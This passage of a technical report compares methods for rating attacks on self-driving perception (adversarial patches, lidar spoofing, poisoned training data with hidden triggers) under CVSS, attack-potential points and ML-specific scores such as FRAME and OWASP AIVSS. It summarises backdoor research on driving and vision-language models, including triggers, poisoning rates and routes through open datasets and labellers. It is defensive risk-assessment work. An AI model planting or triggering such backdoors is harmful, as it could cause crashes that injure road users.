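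The Bluetooth analogy can also apply to the patch, since the camera receives the patch's pattern as light from nearby. A patch with an adjacent vector and low complexity scores 2.84, which is a medium rating. Pavlitska and colleagues also rated their sticker medium, because of physical proximity. A maker that classes the laser as adjacent and the patch as physical needs a reason for the difference. The attacker's contact with the sign is a poor reason, because the sign isn't part of the vehicle.

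A smaller question is how to rate user interaction. A patch does nothing until a vehicle passes, so an analyst could count the driver's decision to take that road as user interaction. With an adjacent attack vector and low attack complexity, this would lower the score to 2.07, near the bottom of the medium range. In a driverless vehicle, the passenger has only chosen a destination, and it would be odd to rate the patch as harder to use for that reason.

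A manufacturer could require its analysts to classify every attack through a sensor as adjacent. The analysts would then agree more often, and a patch attack would no longer automatically be rated very low. But no sensor attack could be rated above medium, even if the pattern were freely available and worked on every pass.

### The same attacks under three methods

The table compares the three rating methods for attacks with severe impact. The attack-potential points are those already calculated from the effort each attack takes. The exploitability scores are based on the assumption that no attack requires privileges or user interaction and that only the new patch has high attack complexity.

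| Attack and assumed vector | Attack potential | Exploitability score | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied patch, physical | 0, high, risk 5 | 0.91, very low, risk 2 | Very low, risk 2 |
| New patch, physical | 23, low, risk 3 | 0.52, very low, risk 2 | Very low, risk 2 |
| New lidar spoofer, adjacent | 21, low, risk 3 | 2.84, medium, risk 4 | Medium, risk 4 |
| New lidar spoofer, physical | 21, low, risk 3 | 0.91, very low, risk 2 | Very low, risk 2 |

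The risk values for the copied patch differ between methods by as much as the severe row of the risk matrix allows. Under the points method, the copied patch is a greater risk than lidar spoofing, but under the other two methods the order reverses if the analyst rates the patch's attack vector as physical and the laser's as adjacent. The choice of method alone might then decide whether a maker that can afford only one countermeasure this year works on sign recognition or on the lidar.

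For attacks on sensors, the attack-potential method seems the better choice. It accounts for design time, skill and equipment, and the maker can correct the rating after testing a patch on the car. Test results could at most move complexity from low to high in the exploitability score, and they have no effect on a rating based on the attack vector alone.

Breier and Hou recommend a similar switch for hardware attacks. They suggest that a maker that normally uses a vector-based method use attack potential for the physical paths whose resistance it has to document or demonstrate. A 4 from one method doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 4 from another, so a maker that mixes methods should at least record which one produced each rating. It might do better to use attack potential throughout, since that method can also handle ordinary network attacks.

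### A score of 10.0 for misclassification

The full CVSS base score has different problems with learned models. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, tried to score a flaw in a training algorithm rather than in a product. The flaw lets attackers make a classifier give a wrong answer of their choice if it was trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights.

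They chose the levels by imagining a plausible bad case. The attacker could force the error remotely, automate the attack and submit inputs without an account, and no user would have to do anything. These levels give the maximum exploitability score of 3.89. They set integrity impact to high because the classifier's output is wrong, and availability impact to high because an attack that made a Tesla change lanes could cause a crash. They ignored confidentiality. They recorded a changed scope, meaning the attack affects something beyond the security boundary of the flawed component, because the flaw is in the classifier but the car's behaviour also changes.

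In the CVSS formula, a high impact has the value 0.56 and no impact has the value 0. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.806
2. Impact with changed scope = 7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.76
3. Base score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) = 10.4, which the formula limits to 10.0

Spring and colleagues thought 10.0 was probably not a reasonable score, or at least was out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They couldn't tell whether the flaw was that bad or whether CVSS was unsuited to it, but suspected the latter, partly because people had already complained that CVSS works badly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots.

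One problem is that a base score should reflect the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what is reasonable for an algorithm that people can use in so many contexts. An analyst can always think of a more dangerous machine that could use the algorithm.

For the patched stop sign, if the analyst keeps the same scope and impacts but sets the attack vector to physical, the base score is 1.08 × (5.76 + 0.91) = 7.21, which CVSS rounds up to 7.3. FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high severity. The same patch can therefore appear as a high-severity flaw in a CVSS report and as a very low feasibility attack in a TARA. The two labels don't contradict each other, because the base score also includes harm, but a manager who sees both could easily think one is wrong.

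The 7.3 is also open to dispute. If perception and braking belong to the same security boundary, the scope is unchanged and the score falls to 6.1. The high availability impact is debatable too, because FIRST defines it as a loss of access to the affected component, and a car that runs a stop sign is still working. Without availability impact, the score is 5.3 if the scope changes and 4.6 if it doesn't. The same patch on the same sign can therefore score from 4.6 to 7.3, depending on how scope and availability are rated.

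Spring and colleagues probably had to record the crash under availability because CVSS 3.1 has no base metric for injury. FIRST lists threats to life among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. In this respect, the vehicle standard rightly uses only the exploitability score and leaves the harm to a separate impact rating.

The exploitability formula in the vehicle standard also leaves out a CVSS metric that would be useful for adversarial patches. In CVSS, an optional step multiplies the base score by a factor for the maturity of attack code. The factor is 0.91 if an attack is only theoretical and 1 if reliable attack tools are widely available. The patch with a base score of 7.3 would score 6.7 (medium severity) in the first case and 7.3 (high) in the second. The adjustment is small, but it raises the score when someone publishes a working pattern.

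### What CVSS 4.0 changes

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, which FIRST released on 1 November 2023, addresses some of these difficulties. The vehicle standard predates version 4.0, and the standard's example uses the older formula.

CVSS version 4.0 added a metric called attack requirements. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, describes these as conditions an attack depends on to succeed, while attack complexity now concerns the defences in the attacker's way. A patch that works only in low evening sun could have low complexity, because the car has no defence against it, and still have an attack requirement. Version 3.1 would have combined both in a single rating. But the new metric has only two levels, none and present, so a patch that needs a particular hour of the day would get the same level as one that needs only daylight.

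Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric. According to the summary page *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, analysts now rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on subsequent systems. For the patched sign, an analyst could record one integrity loss in perception and another in the system that brakes and steers. This removes the argument about whether the scope changed, but the analyst still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

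Two further additions, safety and automatable, seem well suited to this subject. Sysdig, another security company, quotes FIRST's definition of safety as the impact on a person who "can be predictably injured" when someone exploits the flaw. Automatable records whether an attacker can automate the attack across several targets. Both are supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score, so an adversarial patch that could kill a pedestrian would get the same score as an otherwise identical flaw that could hurt no one.

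Safety is a partial exception. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as saying that it also added safety values to the environmental group. An organisation uses that group to adjust a score to its own circumstances, so a vehicle maker could include the danger to road users in its own score, but not in the base score that other people see.

A patch is hard to classify as automatable or not. Somebody has to put up each copy by hand, but each copy can affect every car that passes.

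CVSS 4.0 uses a different method to determine severity, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and this is the change that matters most for the vehicle standard. Code for the new method, distributed by Debian, a Linux project, sorts the metrics into six groups, gives each group a level and uses the six levels together to look up a score in a table. It no longer multiplies four values to get an exploitability score between 0.12 and 3.89, and the standard's four bands can't be applied without that score.

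An analyst who has only a version 4.0 score for a flaw would therefore have to translate its metrics back to version 3.1. The attack vector keeps its four categories, so the method based on the vector alone still works. User interaction can now be none, passive or active, and the last two would presumably become "required". Attack requirements have no counterpart in the old formula. A network attack with low complexity and no other obstacles scores 3.89 (high) if the analyst leaves the requirements out, but 2.22 (medium) if the analyst treats them as high complexity, which is closer to the version 3.1 definition. The standard can't include a translation rule before its second edition, so a maker should write down its own or keep scoring with version 3.1.

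### How far the scores can be trusted

To develop the version 3 formula, FIRST had experts sort real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the result. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, tests how well the equation matches expert opinion. It notes that the specification doesn't explain the values of the constants or why one term is raised to the fifteenth power.

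Twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 combinations of metric levels, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. A program showed them two combinations at a time, and they judged which was more severe and whether the difference was large. Mell and colleagues merged the 12 sets of answers into one ranking by a voting procedure, then looked for scores that agreed with this ranking and were as close as possible to the official ones. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

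The equation therefore represents its maintainers' views quite well, but this is limited support for using it in a TARA. The experts compared combinations that were already filled in, so none of them had to decide whether a patch is physical or adjacent, a choice that can change the feasibility rating by two levels. Mell and colleagues also tested the complete base score, which could match expert opinion even if the exploitability part, the only part the vehicle standard uses, does not.

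Scorers can choose different levels for the same flaw, and one disagreement can be enough to change its rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had language models score nine known software flaws and compared the results with the NVD's. The CVSS levels matched for seven of them, and the other two differed in a single metric. For one of those two, CVE-2019-9042, the NVD entry lists the privileges required as high, while the models chose none. The exploitability score is 1.23 with the NVD's level and 3.89 with the models', which would be low and high feasibility, respectively, in the vehicle standard's bands.

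Seven matches out of nine may overstate how well the models would score a new attack, because all nine flaws already had public scores that the models could have seen in training.

This comparison was a preliminary check for a larger study of attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks, eight for each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction and poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other scoring systems. To do this, they used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI to assign a level to every factor, then combined the answers and reviewed the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks.

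The scores varied very little, so they are little help in deciding which attack to deal with first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors are inadequate for attacks on language models, especially those with a fixed set of levels, as in CVSS. Systems with more general factors separated the attacks better.

Low variation can have other causes, however. Attackers submit many of these attacks as text over a network, so these should have the same attack vector. The three models may also have given stock answers to unfamiliar cases. Without an independent measure of the 56 attacks' severity, it is hard to tell whether the scores fail to reflect real differences or the attacks differ little.

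The study is also weak evidence about perception because none of its attacks had to get through a camera or a lidar. Print quality, distance and sunlight can decide whether a patch works, but they don't affect a prompt typed into a chat window. The CVSS formula does produce similarly uniform ratings for roadside attacks, but that uniformity comes from simple arithmetic. If an analyst classes every roadside attack as physical, a patch that never works, a patch that always works and a laser that needs a team of engineers all get a very low feasibility rating.

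## Rating poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The CVSS formula gives roadside attacks low exploitability scores because the attacker has to be physically present. Someone who poisons training data can work remotely, so the same formula can give that attack the maximum exploitability score of 3.89. In the running example of the poisoned sign classifier, the attack has two stages, which may be years apart. The attacker first plants a backdoor through mislabeled training images of signs that carry a small mark. Later, someone puts the same mark on a real sign.

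### How poisoned data reaches a vehicle

Developers of driving models seldom collect and label all their data themselves. Many start from public datasets, some of which accept images from anyone. Labelling firms pay people to draw boxes around signs and name them, and one of those people could mislabel signs on purpose. Developers also download networks that others have trained (pretrained networks) and fine-tune them by continuing the training on their own data. *Dangerous Cloak* (2022) describes backdoors that enter object detectors through pretrained networks or outsourced training. Cars on the road may also send clips back to the maker for the next round of training. An attacker could stage a scene in front of such a car, but normally couldn't control how the maker labels it.

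During training, software adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The marked stop signs are labelled as a different sign, and the mark reliably distinguishes them from other stop signs, so the network learns to associate the mark with the wrong label. It learns to recognise unmarked signs as usual.

The supplier's tests miss the backdoor if none of the test images has the mark. Test images from the same poisoned collection wouldn't reveal it either, because the few that show marked signs would have the attacker's labels, and the supplier would count the misreadings as correct.

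### Experiments on driving tasks

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) altered at most 100 training images. In one example scene, the four poisoned models rotated the detected lanes by 31 to 39 degrees. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered 10% of the training images for four lane detection models. Their triggers were a patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road, and the poisoned labels made the lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate.

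In digital tests on city streets, the mud trigger had an average success rate of 66.5% to 76.4%, depending on the model. These are shares of lanes that disappeared or lane points that moved as intended, so they aren't comparable with a rate per image. The researchers also photographed cones on closed roads by day and night. On these 100 images, one model's success rate for the sideways shift was 57%, compared with 74% for mud in the digital test.

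An attack's success also depends on the type of road. Liao and colleagues repeated the mud-based attack from *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Against the same kind of model, it succeeded about 90% of the time on motorway images and 55% on city images.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor in sign recognition that is triggered by ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The backdoor worked on 94% to 100% of 104 photographs of real signs, depending on the model and the intended error. However, the paper assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model to a public platform. The result is therefore evidence about downloaded networks, and much weaker evidence about attackers who can only add images to a dataset. The camera was also only five metres from the sign,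 and the success rate fell considerably at distances over 20 metres. A car can brake within 20 metres at 30 mph, but it needs about 40 metres at 50 mph.

Object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as classify them, are harder to poison through data alone. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) tested an earlier data-only attack on everyday photographs. The poisoned detectors reported the attacker's chosen class for over 99% of marked objects, but they also reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of them. When the researchers changed the training procedure as well as the data, the share also reported correctly fell to about 3% or less. An analyst shouldn't assume that an attacker with access only to the data could achieve the same.

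A backdoor in one model can also affect another model trained only on clean data. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. Altering 5% of its training clips taught it to predict an empty road after seeing an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. A cleanly trained planner then used these predictions. In 86% of digital test clips with the rider, the world model erased the rider and the planner kept going, compared with 12.5% for a pipeline without the backdoor.

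The harm from a poisoned vision-language model depends on what the model learns to output. In Ni, Ye and colleagues' *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon triggered a command to accelerate suddenly in 92% of cases on real-world data. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used graffiti combined with a question in another language as the trigger. On the larger of their two models, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when 2.5% of the data was altered and 100% of the time when 10% was altered. All their reported rates for individual tests are multiples of five percentage points, which may mean that they tested only about 20 triggered samples.

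*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that delays the model's answer instead of making it wrong. A faint reflection in the image triggers a long, irrelevant introduction before the answer. In one test, answers grew from 177 to 229 words on average. The impact would depend on whether the car waits for the answer before it brakes.

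| Task and trigger | Data altered | Success with trigger | Performance without trigger | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection, mud | 10% | 66.5–76.4% of lanes or lane points | Accuracy 0.8 to 3.1 points lower | Digital, city images |
| Lane detection, cone | 10% | 57% on 100 images | Not reported separately | Physical |
| Sign recognition, ultraviolet ink | Attacker controls training | 94–100% of images | Detectors' precision 0.14 points lower on average | Physical |
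| World model and planner, yellow rider | 5% | 86% of clips | Slightly better | Digital |
| Vision-language model, graffiti and foreign-language question | 10% | 100% of samples | Most scores higher | Digital |
| Vision-language model, reflection | 10% | 0–46% of samples | Described as normal | Digital |

None of these six tests had a poisoned model drive a car, so the rates don't measure missed stops or collisions. The tests still support a high impact rating for some backdoors, since a planner that ignores an oncoming rider could kill someone. They are also good evidence that performance without the trigger reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. A supplier could easily mistake a drop of one point for ordinary variation between training runs, and wouldn't investigate an improvement.

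### Rating the planting stage with CVSS

An attacker who submits altered images over the internet has a network attack vector. If anyone can contribute and no one else has to take part, the score is 3.89 (high feasibility) for low attack complexity and 2.22 (medium) for high complexity.

High complexity seems the better choice. The attack works only if the supplier chooses the dataset, the supplier's checks miss the altered images, and the backdoor survives training, and the attacker controls none of this. With severe impact, the risk value is then 4 instead of 5.

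The privileges required can lower the score further:

| Access the attacker needs | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None: the dataset is open to anyone | 3.89, high | 2.22, medium |
| An ordinary labeller's account | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low |
| An administrator's account | 1.23, low | 0.71, very low |

An attack through an administrator's account gets the lowest scores, even though it could alter the most images with the least risk of discovery. The low scores make sense for an outsider who first has to steal the account, but not for a disgruntled employee who already has it.

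### How access to the data changes the attack-potential rating

The attack-potential method shows more clearly where the difficulty lies. The illustrative ratings below compare three attackers. The first adds images to an open dataset that the supplier is known to use. The second already works for the labelling firm and knows the supplier's labelling instructions. Both are experts who need up to a month. The third is a team that breaks into the supplier's own systems, which takes more than a month and requires experts in both intrusion and machine learning.

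| Factor | Open dataset | Current labeller | Intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 14 | 42 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value if impact is severe | 5 | 4 | 2 |

All three attackers could plant the same backdoor with the same images, so the difference in risk comes entirely from access. Pavlitska and colleagues' high rating for "easy injection" fits an open dataset but not a closed one. The labeller's rating could easily change with the assumptions about skill and time. If published tools let a proficient person do the work, the sum falls to 11 and feasibility becomes high. If the attacker first has to spend several months getting hired, the original sum rises to 27 and feasibility becomes very low.

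When rating elapsed time, analysts should count only the time the attacker spends working. The supplier may take a year to train the model and put it into a car, but waiting takes no effort, and the attacker can do other things in the meantime. Counting that year would give the open dataset attack 19 points for time and a sum of 25, which would lower its feasibility from high to very low.

### What a single rating leaves out

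A TARA starts from an item in the vehicle, but an attacker may have poisoned the training data before anyone defined that item. The maker can't rely on a control in the car to protect data that the supplier collected two years earlier. If the analysis covers only the vehicle's interfaces, it will probably miss the stage when the attacker plants the poisoned data.

The example matrix does not account for how far an attack spreads, and this omission matters even more for poisoned data than for a patch. A single poisoned dataset can put the same backdoor into every car that runs the model, and into other makers' cars if they buy from the same supplier.

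Road tests provide much less reassurance about a hidden trigger than about a known patch, because a maker that drives past 300 unmarked signs learns nothing about how often the attack succeeds when a sign carries the mark. A maker that doesn't know the trigger can't use a clean test record to justify a lower feasibility rating.

### Why the trigger needs its own rating

Once the backdoor is in the car, the attacker in the running example only has to put a small mark on a sign. This scores 0 points, the same as a copied patch. Other triggers would get quite different ratings.

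The attack in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. Their drivers have to follow particular paths near the target, so there is much less opportunity for this attack than for one that uses a mark on a sign, but it leaves no object behind to find.

The graffiti trigger also needs a question in another language. A bystander can paint a wall but normally can't change the question the car's software sends to its model. With graffiti alone, success averaged 30% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one across the three shares of altered data. With the question alone, success was 85% and 95%. Using the combined rate to rate an attack by a bystander would greatly overestimate the threat.

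The yellow delivery rider may not require an attacker during the second stage, because anyone who happens to ride past in the right clothes could activate the deliberately planted backdoor and cause a crash without intending to. Shuai and colleagues found the same failure in about 25% of clips with a rider in blue and 31% with a yellow bicycle. The maker needs to estimate how often such a trigger appears in normal traffic, as it would estimate exposure in a HARA.

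### Joining the two stages in an attack tree

An attack tree can show that the attacker needs both stages but only one way into the training data. For the running example, it could look like this:

- The car misreads a marked stop sign, which requires both:
  - A backdoor in the model, through any one of these routes:
    - An open dataset: 10 points, high feasibility
    - A current labeller: 14 points, medium
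    - Intruders in the supplier's systems: 42 points, very low
  - The mark on a real sign: 0 points, high

The open dataset is the easiest route, so planting the backdoor is rated high for feasibility. The mark is also rated high, so the complete attack has high feasibility under EVITA's rule for necessary steps. Its risk value is 5 if the impact is severe. If the supplier stops using open data, the labeller becomes the easiest route and the value falls to 4. It falls to 2 only if the supplier also closes that route, for instance by having a second person check every label. A downloaded pretrained network would need its own branch, since closing the other two routes would not remove a backdoor already in the network.

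The same tree gives a strange result with CVSS. Planting the backdoor through an open dataset is rated medium or high, but putting a mark on a sign scores 0.91 if the analyst calls it a physical attack. The whole attack takes the lowest rating, so its feasibility is very low and its risk value is 2. Rating only the planting stage would give a risk value of 4 or 5. The attack-potential method is therefore safer for rating the stages together.

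Even a sound combined rating applies only until someone plants the backdoor. Suppose the supplier discovers that intruders altered its data before it trained the current model. The difficulty of breaking in no longer offers protection, and if the backdoor is in the model, the attacker only has to trigger it. The risk value should rise from 2 to 5. Makers should therefore record the separate ratings for the break-in and the trigger in the TARA, as well as the combined one.

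### Who is responsible for the data

ISO/SAE 21434 treats work shared between companies as distributed cybersecurity activities. Before choosing a supplier, the customer evaluates its ability to do the work securely. The two companies then draw up a cybersecurity interface agreement, which states who does each activity, what information they share and whom to contact about a problem. The customer may be the vehicle maker or a supplier that buys from another supplier.

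For the sign classifier, neither company can easily rate the attack alone. The supplier knows where the images came from and who could change the labels, so it can better estimate the feasibility of planting a backdoor. The maker knows what the car does when it misreads a sign, so it should rate the impact. The interface agreement could require the supplier to report its data sources along with the model's accuracy.

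A pretrained network can reasonably count as a supplied component, since the standard defines a component as a part that is logically and technically separable, and a model file is both. A downloaded network also resembles the standard's off-the-shelf components, such as open-source software libraries, which are not made for a particular customer. A company that uses an off-the-shelf component has to check whether it suits the intended use and is adequately documented. But these components are supposed to be usable without modification, and fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may be better to treat a fine-tuned network as a modified component that needs a new analysis.

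Training data fits the definition less well, because the images are used to develop the car but never become part of it. However, the standard requires companies to manage tools that could affect a product's cybersecurity, which could include labelling and training software. UN Regulation No. 155 also requires makers to manage dependencies on suppliers and service providers, which could include a labelling firm. Neither document has a specific category for training data, so a maker that wants duties to cover it should write them into the contract.

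A free public dataset may have no supplier to sign such a contract. The company using it then has to record the exact version and check the contents itself. If someone has altered 1% of the images, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Reviewers also have to recognise an altered image when they see one. When Liao and colleagues used a vision-language model to look for anomalies in poisoned road images, it flagged only 6% of those with a cone and 3% of those with mud.

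## Scoring methods built for attacks on learned systems

Researchers and security organisations have proposed scores specifically for attacks on machine learning. Some include how often an attack succeeds, which neither a TARA risk value nor a CVSS score reflects. Others include how visible the attack is or how much the system can do without human approval.

### Which attacks people are likely to use

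*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) ranks physical attacks by "daily-life risk", the likelihood that someone will use a type of attack in real life. The paper's example is laser attacks, which have worked well in experiments but need equipment that can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. An attacker may well choose something simpler.

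One survey of 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 sorts the attacks into eight types. It identifies seven metrics that affect whether an attacker would choose a type: the knowledge the attack requires, its effectiveness, its robustness to weather and light, how easy it is to deploy, its stealth, its cost, and whether researchers have tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. The risk score is the product of the seven values.

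Only deployability, stealth and cost have been scored so far. Each scores 1 at the level most favourable to the attacker, 2/3 at the middle level and 1/3 at the least favourable.

| Attack type | Deployability | Stealth | Cost | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
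| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The printed image comes first because anyone can put up a picture of a person, and passers-by may take it for an advertisement. A patch gets a lower stealth value because its pattern looks like noise.

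The patched stop sign therefore scores 0.67 and laser spoofing 0.04, a ratio of 18 to 1. Under attack-potential points, a new patch was slightly harder than a new lidar spoofer. The methods disagree mainly because Chakraborty and Chen's three metrics leave out the months an expert may spend designing the patch, which makes their ranking closer to one for an attacker who copies a published attack.

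Stealth is the most useful addition for a TARA because it distinguishes a patch on a stop sign from a bag over the sign. The bag would presumably get 1 for deployability, 1/3 for stealth and 1 for cost, giving it an overall score of 0.33, half the patch's score.

### Small changes that reorder the ranking

The scores aren't probabilities, though they look like them. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use the attack, which Chakraborty and Chen don't claim. They justify multiplying the values on the grounds that they designed the metrics to be independent. Even if the metrics were fully independent, calculating a probability would also require the overall likelihood of each attack type, which nobody knows.

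The three metrics don't look independent either. Bulky laser equipment costs more, takes more effort to set up and is easier to see, so its bulk lowers the score three times. If bulk counted only once, the laser would score 0.33 instead of 0.04.

The ranking also depends on the value of the middle level. If it were 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would fall to 0.25 and the 3D object would take third place with 0.33. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say a user study is needed to obtain the actual ones. They planned to run that study and to score the other four metrics.

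Leaving out effectiveness matters most for the patch. Nearly all the patches tested on commercial cars failed, which could justify the lowest value for effectiveness. The patch would then score 0.67 × 1/3 = 0.22, below a 3D object that keeps its full 0.33. The 3D object would need its own test before anyone relied on that order, because if it also got 1/3 for effectiveness, its score would fall to 0.11, below the patch's.

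The score measures how likely an attack is, not how much harm it does, so a poster that makes a car brake gently can rank above a patch that sends a car through a junction. The score therefore can't replace the risk value in a TARA, but an analyst could use it alongside the feasibility rating, for instance to decide which of several easy attacks to test first. Chakraborty and Chen describe no use of the score by a vehicle maker, and their work carries a disclaimer that it isn't a standard, specification or regulation.

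### FRAME and published success rates

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated risk assessment for any machine-learning system. The people who run the system fill in a separate questionnaire for each type of attacker, covering what the model does, how it is protected and how much damage various failures would cause. For a sign classifier, a maker could fill in one questionnaire for a bystander and another for a labeller, since the two would have very different access to the training data.

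The second input is a list of attacks, with the conditions each one requires and the kinds of damage it can cause. The third is a dataset of success rates from published papers. If the dataset includes no attack on a similar system under similar conditions, FRAME gradually relaxes its search criteria and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Feasibility = the product of the questionnaire scores for every condition the attack needs, which FRAME converts to a logarithmic scale and then to a range from 0 to 1
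2. Likelihood = feasibility × success rate, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack
3. Overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)
4. Risk score = 10 × overall likelihood × impact, with a maximum of 10

FRAME gives some attacks a score of zero regardless of the rest of the calculation. For example, if the attacker can see only the model's decisions, any attack that needs the model's weights or confidence scores gets a zero. Such an attacker could still use a patch designed on another model.

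Suppose the patch has a physical feasibility of 0.8, an impact of 1 and no digital version. RP2, one of the hiding attacks on research models, succeeded in 56.8% of images but in a calculated 6.6% of passes. The patch scores 10 × 0.8 × 0.568 = 4.5 with the rate per image, but 0.5 with the rate per pass. FRAME can express something that a TARA's risk value can't, but its score depends on what counts as a trial. Shapira and colleagues store the attacked model, the test dataset and the evaluation environment with each rate, but describe no field for whether the rate is per image, per pass or per vehicle outcome.

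Published rates may also be too high for a particular car, as they were in the tests on commercial cars. Relaxing the search criteria can't correct for this if nearly all the available results come from research models.

A language model extracted the records from the papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. That may be accurate enough for an average over many papers, but an analyst should check the individual records behind a high-risk rating.

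### Problems in FRAME's arithmetic

Shapira and colleagues say that impact should rise with the number of kinds of damage and their severity, but their printed formula makes it fall. The formula subtracts the severity of each kind of damage from 1 and multiplies the results, so an attack with the maximum severity of 1 would have an impact of zero. The researchers presumably meant to subtract this product from 1. Two kinds of damage with a severity of 0.5 each would then give an impact of 0.75 instead of 0.25.

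Converting feasibility to a range from 0 to 1 also makes scores hard to compare between systems. FRAME sets the ends of this range using the lowest and highest values among the attacks in each mode. If these come from the system under assessment, as the description suggests, its easiest attack always gets 1, and a safeguard that made every attack half as feasible would leave the scores almost unchanged. This may not matter to a maker deciding which attack on one car to address first, but it does matter to a maker checking whether this year's car is safer than last year's.

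FRAME can also update a score after adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on adversarial inputs to make it more resistant. FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining. In Shapira and colleagues' example, a score of 6.0 and a remaining success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the success rate before retraining. If that earlier rate was 60%, and the attack has only one mode, halving the rate should halve the score to 3.0. Under FRAME's rule, even retraining that left the rate at 60% would reduce the score to 3.6.

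Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems that organisations use, including a malware filter for email, a model that ranks product reviews and a system for steering satellite beams. None of the six was a vehicle. The people who worked with each system said whether they agreed that the top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and rated them together, giving an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy, 9.2 for the accuracy of individual scores and 8.9 for relevance.

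This suggests that experts find the rankings plausible. However, they were shown the rankings before judging them, and people often find a reasonable list convincing once they see it. A stronger test would be to have the experts rank the attacks before seeing the rankings, or to compare the scores with the results of real attacks on the same systems.

A carmaker applying FRAME would also have to decide where the system ends. For systems with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest one questionnaire per model and a merged list of risks. A carmaker could assess sign recognition and planning that way, but the list wouldn't show whether the planner catches a misread sign. A TARA handles that better because it rates impact by what happens on the road.

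### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). An early version, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, concentrated on language models and cloud services, but its developers considered it applicable to many kinds of AI. By version 0.5, OWASP had organised the document around software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as databases or email. Version 0.8, announced in a March 2026 press release (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), has the same focus.

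In version 0.8, OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score of a flaw and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.50 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 1 if attackers are already using the flaw. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

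OWASP's definition requires an agent to pursue goals, plan, and act through external tools. A sign classifier alone doesn't fit that definition. A driverless car comes closer because it plans and acts on what its sensors detect, so the illustrative values below treat the whole car as the agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval | 1 |
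| Tools | Has broad access to powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Turns written or spoken prompts directly into actions | 0 |
| Context | Bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Gives highly variable results with weak limits | 0.5 |
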